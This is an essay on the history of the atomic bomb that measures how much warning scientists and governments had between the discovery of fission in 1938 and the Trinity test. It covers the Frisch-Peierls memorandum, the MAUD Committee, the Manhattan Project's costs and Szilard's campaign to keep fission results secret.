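# How scientists and states used the time between nuclear fission and the atomic bomb

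## Fission, the bomb and the meaning of lead time

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones, which releases a large amount of energy. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two radiochemists in Berlin, discovered it in uranium in December 1938. Roughly six and a half years later, on 16 July 1945, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. For almost all of that time, some physicists knew that a bomb might be possible. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity.

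The years between the discovery of fission and the atomic bomb gave scientists and governments warning as well as time to work. They could hide the discovery, race to build the weapon, check whether it might do far more damage than anyone intended, or seek an agreement before anyone had it. People who think about artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in what this time achieved and who benefited. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the bomb as a reference case for later technologies, though he likens it to a traveller's account of a neighbouring country and warns against using it as a map. Judging what the time achieved requires knowing roughly how much of it there was, which depends on a little physics.

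### Neutrons and the chain reaction

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so the positively charged nucleus does not repel them. The two fragments weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass appears as energy. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts per molecule in a chemical reaction. That is still far too little energy for anyone to feel, and a useful explosion needs more than a hundred billion billion fissions in very quick succession.

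When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, causing a chain reaction. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, which three groups measured in March 1939. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had just fled to Columbia University in New York, led one group. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in the same building, led another, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the third in Paris. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) puts the true value at about 2.5.

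A chain reaction needs more than one neutron per fission, but that isn't enough. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the Smyth Report (the technical account that the US government released in August 1945), describes four things that can happen to each neutron. It can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by an impurity, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, or cause another fission. The reaction sustains itself only if the surplus from fission exceeds all the losses.

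Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of fissile material, which grows with the square of its radius, while fissions happen throughout the volume, which grows with the cube. A larger lump therefore loses a smaller share of its neutrons, and above a certain size the reaction no longer dies out. The smallest amount that will sustain the reaction is the critical mass. In the summer of 1940, physicists commonly put the critical mass for a bomb at between one and one hundred kilograms, so estimates of how much very scarce material would have to be produced varied by a factor of one hundred.

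The material is scarce because natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Uranium-235 fissions with neutrons of any speed, and most readily with slow ones. Uranium-238 fissions only with very fast neutrons, and it absorbs those of intermediate speed. Neutrons leave a fission fast and slow down in collisions, passing through the range where uranium-238 absorbs them, so a block of natural uranium will not sustain a chain reaction however large it is.

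One remedy is a moderator, a material made of light atoms that slows neutrons down. If lumps of uranium are placed in a lattice of very pure graphite, most neutrons slow down in the graphite, and by the time they return to the uranium they are moving too slowly for uranium-238 to capture many of them. Heavy water, made with a heavier form of hydrogen, also works. This arrangement is a nuclear reactor, then called a "pile". Fermi's team ran the first one in Chicago on 2 December 1942. It held 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and it started at a power of half a watt.

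A reactor of this kind cannot serve as a bomb, partly because of its size and partly because its chain reaction is too slow. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, explained the second reason in a secret paper for the British government, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. With slow neutrons, the number of neutrons takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In about the same time, the heated uranium would fly apart and stop the reaction, with little more effect than ordinary explosive. With fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the same growth takes about four billionths of a second. Fifty-six such steps would multiply one neutron to the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium in less than a quarter of a millionth of a second.

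### Two routes to a bomb

A bomb therefore needs a material that sustains a chain reaction with fast neutrons, in a fairly pure state. There were two candidates.

Uranium-235 occurs in nature, but it is chemically identical to uranium-238, so no chemical process will separate them. Their masses differ by just over 1 percent, and every method of separation exploits that small difference. For instance, a uranium gas can be passed through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. By 1940 nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale except those of hydrogen, where one weighs twice as much as the other. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US government's official history, estimates that a single laboratory instrument of that year would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram of uranium-235. Once enough has been produced, the weapon is comparatively simple.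 A charge in a gun barrel fires one piece of uranium into another, and together they exceed the critical mass.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a reactor can make it. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns, in two steps of radioactive decay, into plutonium-239, which fissions at least as readily as uranium-235. The reactor can run on natural uranium, and chemists can extract the plutonium because it is a different element. The hard part is designing the bomb, because plutonium from a reactor also contains plutonium-240, an isotope that tends to set off the chain reaction early. In a gun-type bomb, the pieces would come together too slowly and the bomb would fizzle. The designers at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory under the theoretical physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had to use implosion, in which explosives surrounding the plutonium squeeze it inward from all sides at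 once.

The United States followed both routes at the same time. Trinity tested the plutonium design, and a bomb of that design destroyed much of Nagasaki three and a half weeks later. The uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, so the official Hiroshima yield of 15,000 tons means that roughly three-quarters of a kilogram split.

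Weart lists nine discoveries that opened these routes, beginning with artificial radioactivity in 1934. The last three, in spring 1940, were that carbon works as a moderator, that a reactor would make a fissionable new element, and that enough uranium-235 for a bomb could be obtained. Scientists published the early discoveries and kept the later ones secret. By the middle of 1940 they had worked out both routes in theory, though no one person had all the results.

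### Where the count begins

Lead time is the time between the first credible sign that a dangerous technology is possible and its arrival. For the atomic bomb, the arrival is easy to date, but the first credible sign is harder because people found different signs convincing at different times.

| Date | Event | Distance from Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard conceives of a neutron chain reaction | 11 years 10 months before |
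| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | 6 years 7 months before |
| April 1939 | Joliot-Curie's team publishes its count of neutrons per fission | 6 years 3 months before |
| October 1939 | President Franklin Roosevelt receives Albert Einstein's warning and sets up a uranium committee | 5 years 9 months before |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum | 5 years 4 months before |
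| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, takes command of the US project | 2 years 10 months before |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders | 10 weeks before |
| 31 May 1945 | The Interim Committee, which advises Secretary of War Henry Stimson, meets to discuss use of the bomb | 6½ weeks before |
| 11 June 1945 | Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck sign the Franck Report | 5 weeks before |
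| 16 July 1945 | Trinity | – |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima | 3 weeks after |
| 14 June 1946 | The financier Bernard Baruch presents the US plan for international control | 11 months after |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | 4 years 1 month after |

The longest count of lead time, nearly twelve years, starts in 1933, when Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction on a London street. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, while the BBC's *A Point of View* chooses October, since Szilard told the story in two versions. He had a mechanism but still needed an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He suspected beryllium, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, and they were right about the reactions he then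 had in mind. Szilard believed in it enough to patent it and persuade the British government to keep it secret, but his conviction alone gave governments no time to prepare.

The count could also have started in 1934, when Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without knowing. Almost five years passed before anyone understood the result, as Segrè, a member of the group, recalled in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989). The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof, and few paid attention.

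December 1938 has a much better claim. Atomic Archive dates Hahn and Strassmann's publication to 6 January 1939, and the explanation by Frisch and his aunt Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled from Germany to Sweden, to 11 February. The news was sound, public and easy to build on. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. But a bomb requires more than a chain reaction. In 1939 most physicists who imagined an atomic bomb thought it would need tons of natural uranium. Fermi, the French team and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose judgement carried most weight in the field, all doubted that anybody would build one soon, and they were right about the bomb as they then conceived it.

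The first credible sign that an aircraft could carry an atomic bomb was probably the memorandum of March 1940, in which Frisch and Peierls concluded that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that their estimate of the critical mass was far too low but their analysis was fundamentally sound. The memorandum gave five years and four months of warning before the first bomb test in July 1945, but only to the few people in Britain who were allowed to read it.

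The last starting point is when the United States committed in earnest. Ord dates this to September 1942, when Groves took over and the project received a high priority for materials. Trinity came one day short of two years and ten months after his appointment on 17 September. Gosling holds that no single decision created the project, but thinks the essential pieces were in place by 19 January 1942, when Roosevelt approved a report from Vannevar Bush, the head of his wartime science office. Counting from then gives three and a half years. Counting from 28 December 1942, when Roosevelt approved the full production plants, gives a little over two and a half.

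Whichever date is used, this last figure differs in kind from the others. It measures how long a rich country at war took to build the bomb once it was trying hard, and is a poor guide to how much warning anyone had. Ord divides the whole span from fission to a working bomb into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. (By his own dates, the first period, up to October 1939, is nearer ten months.) More than half of the lead time had therefore passed before the main effort began. The length of the lead time also depended partly on what people did during it. An earlier commitment might well have shortened it, and without the war it might have been a good deal longer.

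Writers who draw lessons from the case start from different dates. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, opens in September 1933, while Ord counts from the discovery of fission. The earlier start adds more than five years. December 1938 seems the most defensible default, since fission was the first sign that was both correct and available to experts everywhere. "Lead time" without qualification here means the six and a half years from then to Trinity.

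### Before and after Trinity

The Trinity test of July 1945 divides the story into two periods. Before it, nobody knew for certain that an atomic bomb would work, and for most of that time the people who worried about one did so in wartime secrecy. After it, the weapon existed, and the world learned of it on 6 August, when President Harry Truman announced the Hiroshima raid. The American monopoly lasted from Trinity until August 1949.

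The Baruch Plan, the American proposal to put atomic energy under an international body, came eleven months after the test, so it was a use of the American monopoly and not of the time before the bomb. It is still sometimes the first thing people mention when asked what anyone did to prevent an arms race. Some of the thinking behind international control is older. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, where the project did its reactor research, wrote about it in July 1944, and Bush was urging international agreements by that September.

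The length of the warning also varied widely from person to person. Truman became president on 12 April 1945, and Stimson and Groves briefed him on the project on 25 April, less than twelve weeks before Trinity. Many of the project's own workers learned what they had been making only when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. Newspaper readers had seen discussion of uranium explosives in 1939 and 1940, before the subject became secret.

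The Soviet Union first tested a bomb ten years and eight months after the discovery of fission, and for the last four of those years its scientists knew that a bomb could work. Ord counts that fact among the most important secrets of the Manhattan Project, and the United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima.

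## From recognising the danger to committing resources

The world's six and a half years of warning covered four different situations: people could conceive of a bomb, experts thought one likely, a government knew of the possibility, and a government had committed serious money to it. These began years apart and in an odd order. The British and American governments both heard that a bomb might be possible while most of the physicists who understood the subject still doubted that anyone could build one.

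| Situation | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb is conceivable | From 1903 as speculation, from early 1939 with a known mechanism | The same |
| The government knows of the possibility | April 1939 | March 1939 (Navy), October 1939 (President) |
| Experts think a bomb likely | March 1940 (two physicists), July 1941 (an official committee) | November 1941 |
| The government commits | Spring 1940, to research only | October 1939 to research, 1942 to production |

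### What Szilard had in 1934

Speculation about atomic weapons began long before the discovery of fission, and *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces nearly forty years of it. The chemist Frederick Soddy suggested in 1903 that the earth was a store of explosives waiting for a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. The people who knew most about nuclei were usually the most sceptical. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was talking "moonshine".

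That remark bothered Szilard, who had read Wells. He took a scheme to Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew that such particles rarely hit anything. Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

The neutron scheme was better, but the patent that Szilard filed in 1934 shows how far he still was from a bomb. In his example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs that neutron and emits another bound pair. Each step leaves only one particle to continue the chain, so the reaction cannot grow, and bound pairs of neutrons are unstable anyway. He also suggested that beryllium might absorb one neutron and release two separate ones. That chain would grow, but the reaction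 uses up energy instead of releasing it. He described how to draw off heat to drive a turbine, but he did not describe a weapon and could not name a fuel that would work. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium as candidates, but he cut the passage.

Szilard had the general condition for a chain reaction right, but nobody then knew of a process that met it, as the historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in 2014 (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). Wellerstein thinks that people who considered Szilard something of a crank were perhaps right, given what they knew. Even Szilard gave up for a while. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, asking it to withdraw the patent because his latest candidate element, indium, had failed. Hahn and Strassmann had just discovered fission, and on 26 January 1939 Szilard cabled London to ignore his letter.

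Szilard's five years of thinking helped him see at once what to measure when the news of fission came. But the British government could not have done much with his warning in 1934. He planned to fire neutrons at many elements and see what happened. Fermi's group in Rome was already doing that, and it misread the result when it tested uranium.

### Why physicists doubted a bomb in 1939

Within weeks of the discovery of fission, atomic bombs went from an idea in novels to an ordinary topic of conversation among scientists. Oppenheimer at first thought he had proved fission impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs. *Science News Letter*, a magazine for the general reader, connected fission with explosives on 11 February 1939. In May a *New York Times* writer claimed that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole 100 miles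 wide. According to Badash and colleagues, nobody who could read had any excuse in 1939 for not knowing that such weapons were conceivable.

Far fewer people thought atomic bombs were likely. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) describes how Szilard believed a bomb was possible, while Fermi, who worked with him at Columbia, was sceptical. Fermi spent the summer of 1939 studying cosmic rays. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton on 16 April that nobody could separate enough uranium-235: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." Frisch reasoned that if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, no uranium deposits would remain. In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College London thought a uranium power source had an even chance of working and an explosive a much smaller one. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb was out of the question. Even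 Szilard expected a fast-neutron bomb to be too heavy for an aircraft, though a boat might carry one.

These were good judgements about natural uranium, which will not make a bomb with or without a moderator. Bohr was also right that separating uranium-235 would take an industrial effort on a national scale, although he exaggerated its size.

Almost nobody asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Separating kilograms would be very expensive but possible, while separating tons would be hopeless. Peierls published a formula for the critical mass in 1939 but put no numbers into it, because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. Ord reports that for two years the American programme did not consider a uranium-235 bomb that worked with fast neutrons, until the British explained it.

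The doubts also affected what physicists thought was worth discussing. Most of those Badash and colleagues studied assumed that the next generation would build the bomb, if anyone did. The historians looked for scientists who refused such work on moral grounds and found several, but none in 1939. Most refused in 1942 or later.

### What governments did with an unlikely danger

Governments still heard about the danger early. In March 1939 George Pegram, the dean at Columbia, put Fermi in touch with the US Navy, although Pegram thought a bomb improbable. The officers were more interested in an engine that would let submarines stay under water indefinitely. The Navy offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which agreed to do the research but turned down the money.

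The French measurement of neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April 1939, and the British moved faster. Thomson and a Cambridge colleague took the matter to the government, and four days after publication the minister in charge of co-ordinating defence was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure the uranium held by a Belgian mining company. The company had little in stock but promised to report any unusual interest. This was a sensible precaution, at almost no cost, against something improbable.

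In the summer of 1939 Szilard went to see Einstein, who had not heard of the chain reaction, to ask for help in keeping Belgian uranium out of German hands. This led to a letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. It warned of a bomb that could destroy a whole port if carried in by boat. Szilard suggested only that the President appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, tell government departments about their progress, see to the supply of ore and look for private donors. He did not ask for government money. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, waited for a good moment and delivered the letter on 11 October, after war had begun in Europe.

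Roosevelt responded by setting up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. When it met on 21 October, the discussion turned to whether weapons or morale won wars. Eugene Wigner, a physicist and friend of Szilard, remarked that if morale did, the Army could manage with a much smaller procurement budget. The Army's representative gave in and promised $6,000, mainly for graphite. The small sum is less surprising given that neither the Army nor the Navy spent more than seven million dollars a year on research of any kind in the late 1930s.

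The committee then did very little that led towards a bomb. Its task was to fund experiments to show whether a reactor or a bomb was feasible during the war. According to Wellerstein, the American view by about 1941 was that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to justify the effort. He doubts that the Einstein letter changed the date of the bomb, because some other office would have set up a similar committee, though he admits that this is speculation. Badash and colleagues consider the letter a little more important, since it overcame a strong reluctance to fund university research, but they also think a bomb project was likely without it. Wellerstein's case seems stronger, because the impulse that changed American policy came from Britain. The committee's most useful work was supporting the graphite experiments, which led to Fermi's reactor.

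### Six hundred grams

In February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls, his colleague at the University of Birmingham, what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had a formula for critical mass, so they put in the numbers for uranium-235.

Frisch and Peierls calculated the critical radius from the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels through the metal before it hits a nucleus. This distance is shorter when the nuclei are more tightly packed and when each presents a larger target, or cross-section. They assumed a fission cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which gives a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres. With 2.3 neutrons per fission, Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

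The modern figure for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed (2025) in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of more than seventy. Reed attributes the error to the cross-section they used. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) finds that this cross-section was twenty times larger than the value known in 1940, and that they also ignored scattering, in which neutrons bounce off nuclei without splitting them. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the oversized cross-section made the estimated mass far too small. Ignoring scattering partly offset this error, because scattered neutrons take longer to escape, which lowers the critical mass.

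Their production plan depended on the same number. They imagined 100,000 tubes that would separate isotopes using a temperature difference and together yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days and 46 kilograms about fifteen months. The method was also a poor choice. The Americans later found that it could not enrich uranium to weapons grade and used it only as a first stage.

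The Frisch–Peierls memorandum made it possible for engineers to estimate the cost of a bomb. In the part written for officials, Frisch and Peierls compared the explosion to 1,000 tons of dynamite and expected it to wreck the centre of a big city. They added that the likely number of civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. Mark Oliphant, the Australian who ran their department, passed the paper to Tizard, who asked Thomson to form a committee. Tizard and Thomson had both thought a bomb improbable the year before. The government barred Frisch and Peierls from the committee because they were refugees, but Thomson used them as consultants.

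The mistakenly low figure may well have helped the paper get a hearing. Britain's later decisions did not depend on it, because support for work on the bomb grew even as the estimates rose.

### MAUD and the American change of mind

Thomson's group, code-named the MAUD Committee, spent more than a year checking the idea and experimenting with isotope separation. Its members said they had started with "more skepticism than belief", but they ended by recommending a bomb project at the highest priority (MAUD Committee, 1941). They proposed a weapon containing 25 pounds of uranium-235, equal in effect to 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant costing about £5 million would produce enough for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The members acknowledged that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because a chain reaction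 with fast neutrons needs a critical mass. A government would therefore have to pay for most of the plant before it found out whether the bomb worked.

Britain sent the report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists, according to Ord. Oliphant flew over in 1941 to find out why nobody had replied, discovered this, and went to Ernest Lawrence, the head of the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. The two of them then pressed the case in Washington. Nothing in this account, which is the usual one, seems to be false, but it makes Briggs look more important than he was. Bush, who had far more power, received a draft through his own London office in July 1941, according to Gosling and to *The MAUD Report* from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. American scientists had also been in contact with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, according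 to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. The Americans therefore had access to the information before Oliphant arrived, and his contribution was to argue for it in person as someone who believed it.

Expert opinion changed quickly. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported on uranium in May and July, and Bush found the July report disappointing. Its third report, on 6 November, dealt directly with the uranium-235 bomb and found its feasibility "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". Lawrence was one of the signatories. The committee estimated the mass required at between 2 and 100 kilograms, a very wide range that includes the correct value. It also suggested reorganising the whole uranium programme, and Bush took control of the work from Briggs's committee. Ord writes that the American programme was stuck under Briggs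 for three years, but it was closer to two.

From then on there were official forecasts, which can be set against what happened.

| Forecast | Cost | First bomb |
|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, mid-1941 | £5 million for the separation plant | Material ready by the end of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | $50–100 million for the separation plant, about $30 million for the rest | Late 1944 to late 1945 |
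| Bush, late 1942 | $400 million in all | End of 1944 or beginning of 1945 |
| Outcome | $1.83 billion in all | July 1945 |

The two American forecasts were accurate on time but far off on cost. Wellerstein calls Bush's accuracy something of a coincidence, since the project did not make the bombs quite as he had expected. The Academy was similarly lucky, since one of the two separation methods it judged adequate was the centrifuge, which the project later abandoned. But the accuracy on time and the error on cost are probably connected. The managers had to finish before the war ended, so whenever a method ran into trouble, they spent more money to stay on schedule.

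### What the money bought

By Ord's accounting, the three years of minor commitment cost about $15 million in total. The three years of major commitment cost about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (almost entirely for uranium-235) | 60% |
| – gaseous diffusion plant | 26% |
| – electromagnetic plant | 24% |
| – everything else at the site | 10% |
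| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and crew training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to two industrial sites that made small quantities of enriched uranium and plutonium. Scientific work took 8 per cent, half of it for designing the bomb. About two-thirds of the total went on construction, much of it because nobody knew which production method would work and the Army built plants for several at once. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

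Employment on the project peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, about one in every thousand people in the United States. Conditions were bad and many left, so around half a million people worked on it at some point, most of them without scientific training. The country was so large that the project still took only a small fraction of its resources, not the "entire efforts of a country" that Bohr had expected. Spending in the peak year was about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, and the whole project cost as much as nine days of the war.

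### How many of the years were usable

The United States could not simply have spent this money earlier, so these figures do not show that it wasted three years by spending too little. The Academy's report listed work that had to come before any large spending: building trial separators, obtaining samples of uranium-235, and measuring how readily fast neutrons split it. Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that a few very able people can make, from "grind", which money and labour can buy. Until 1941 the project was short of insight, and nobody could order a factory before knowing roughly how much uranium-235 it had to produce.

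Insight needed little money, though, and some of it could have come sooner. In February 1939 Bohr identified uranium-235 as the isotope that slow neutrons split, and by that June Peierls was working on his formula. The rough calculation that changed British policy needed little else, but nobody made it until February 1940. Britain then spent about sixteen months on the substantial work of checking it, and the Americans took a few more months to accept the result. A government that had taken the remote possibility more seriously in 1939 could have paid a handful of theorists to look for a case in which the doubters were wrong. That might have saved a year, and it would have cost too little to show up in Ord's table.

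How much warning governments had depended on the cost of the precaution. They could take inexpensive precautions from the spring of 1939, as Britain showed with the Belgian uranium, which gave them about six years. Expensive precautions required experts who would vouch for the danger, and the United States had such experts from November 1941, three years and eight months before the Trinity test.

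Anyone who hoped to settle the future of the weapon before it was built had even less time. In 1939, physicists who expected the next generation to deal with the bomb had little reason to press for an agreement about it. American experts came to believe in the bomb a month before the country entered the war, and Roosevelt approved Bush's report the following January. About eleven weeks passed between the US government having good reason to think a bomb would work and starting to build one, or ten months if the start is dated to the appointment of Groves.

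## Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret

In early 1939, physicists could stop publishing their fission research, a precaution that required no government action and almost no money. Szilard began asking them to do so within weeks of the news of fission. He failed that spring but largely succeeded a year later.

Szilard was asking for self-censorship, meaning that scientists would choose to withhold their own results. Nobody could prosecute a physicist who ignored him, whereas under state classification a government decides who may read a result and can prosecute anyone who reveals it. Scientists also ordinarily delay publication to protect their priority, the credit for being first. They want to stop competitors from using a hint to reach the next result before them, and they publish as soon as they are ready. Szilard instead wanted to share results with competitors in friendly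 countries and keep those results from Germany for as long as they were dangerous.

### The design

Szilard outlined a secrecy scheme in 1935, four years before he needed one. He suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that results in the "dangerous zone" should go only to nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists, who did not believe in his chain reaction, showed little enthusiasm. Many scientists of the time also thought that secrecy would corrupt science as well as slow it down, because errors survive when nobody can criticise them openly.

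The full version of the scheme dates from 31 March 1939. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until everyone was certain that publication could do no harm. Meanwhile, the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. This met the usual objections that authors would lose credit and that colleagues would be unable to check their work.

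It worked less well for young physicists, because a paper that few people have read does little to help them find a post. Weart thinks younger men at Columbia had probably raised this with Szilard. When Szilard later discussed secrecy with Briggs, the chairman of Roosevelt's uranium committee, he proposed a special fund to supplement the salaries of physicists who were not yet established and were withholding their work, but the committee took no action.

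### A letter that asked for very little

Szilard meant to start his campaign in January 1939, but a bad cold kept him in bed in Princeton for a week or more. By the time he recovered, Fermi had also thought of the chain reaction and had talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, passed on Szilard's request to keep the idea secret.

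Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Szilard recalled the conversation in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking every precaution.

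Around this time, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot-Curie in Paris. It read "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard took this for ordinary caution about priority and guessed that the experiments were on fission. Nobody knows what the telegram referred to, because Joliot-Curie had not begun his fission experiments when Halban's correspondent left Paris. But he was working on fission by the time Szilard wrote to him on 2 February.

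In *America 1938 through November 1940*, part of an outline for his memoirs, Szilard wrote that he had wanted an agreement to keep neutron emission, if it occurred, secret within America, Britain and France. He also remembered telling Joliot that there should be no publication. Their letters show that what Szilard wrote to Joliot was much weaker. He called his letter a precaution that he hoped would be unnecessary, and said its only purpose was to explain a cable he might send in some weeks. He mentioned bombs that would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments. But he also wrote that physicists in New York had not yet reached a conclusion about withholding papers, and that they would take Joliot's opinion seriously if he thought some results should not be published.

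Fermi, already a famous physicist, wrote to Joliot two days later. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not bring up secrecy. His letter told the Paris team that they had a competitor, but only Szilard, who had no job, had told them that a request for secrecy might follow. When no cable came, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March *Nature* published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

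The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group confirmed the result with a different experiment. On 15 March German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and the next day the physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Three days later, in Washington, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi about whether to publish. Fermi held that publication was basic to the morality of science, but he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's view. He agreed to delay printing.

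Then they learned of the French note, and Fermi concluded that they had nothing left to hide. Szilard answered that the French had not published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if Columbia kept silent, Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy too, because Columbia would know his results while he would not know Columbia's. This argument assumes that laboratories compete mainly for information. They also compete for credit and money, and a laboratory that publishes while its competitors keep quiet gains more of both. Fermi was not convinced, and the two men left the decision to Pegram, the dean.

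### Joliot's refusal

While Pegram hesitated, Szilard's friends tried to recruit physicists abroad. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, knew Halban well, so he signed the cable of 31 March that proposed the full scheme to the French. He sent another cable to Patrick Blackett, a leading physicist in Manchester, and Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge. Wigner stressed the urgency, because Americans who delayed publication would lose out if physicists elsewhere kept publishing.

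The British agreed almost at once. Blackett and fellow physicist John Cockcroft promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could hide an important result from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. The nuclear physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, who as editor of the *Physical Review* handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined, leaving only the French to agree.

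A journalist's mistake partly shaped what happened next. The Carnegie group had seen uranium give off neutrons some seconds after fission. These delayed neutrons come from the radioactive fragments and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Science Service, an American news agency, publicised them on 24 February under a headline about an explosive chain reaction. On 16 March it mistakenly reported the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result, when the French had found the neutrons that fission itself releases. The French very likely saw this report. If so, they read that Americans had made their discovery first and that the secret was already in the newspapers.

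Around 5 April the French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, citing the Science Service story. They also pointed out that Szilard's promised cable had never arrived. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie paper concerned harmless delayed neutrons and that its authors had agreed to cooperate, and he asked whether the French would delay their papers too. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and favored publishing now.

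He gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April. Other laboratories were working on the problem, and newspapers and journals in France and abroad had already explained how much energy was involved. He accepted an agreement in principle, but said it would have to cover every laboratory that might take up the question. Taken literally, that would include the German laboratories, from which Szilard wanted to hide the results.

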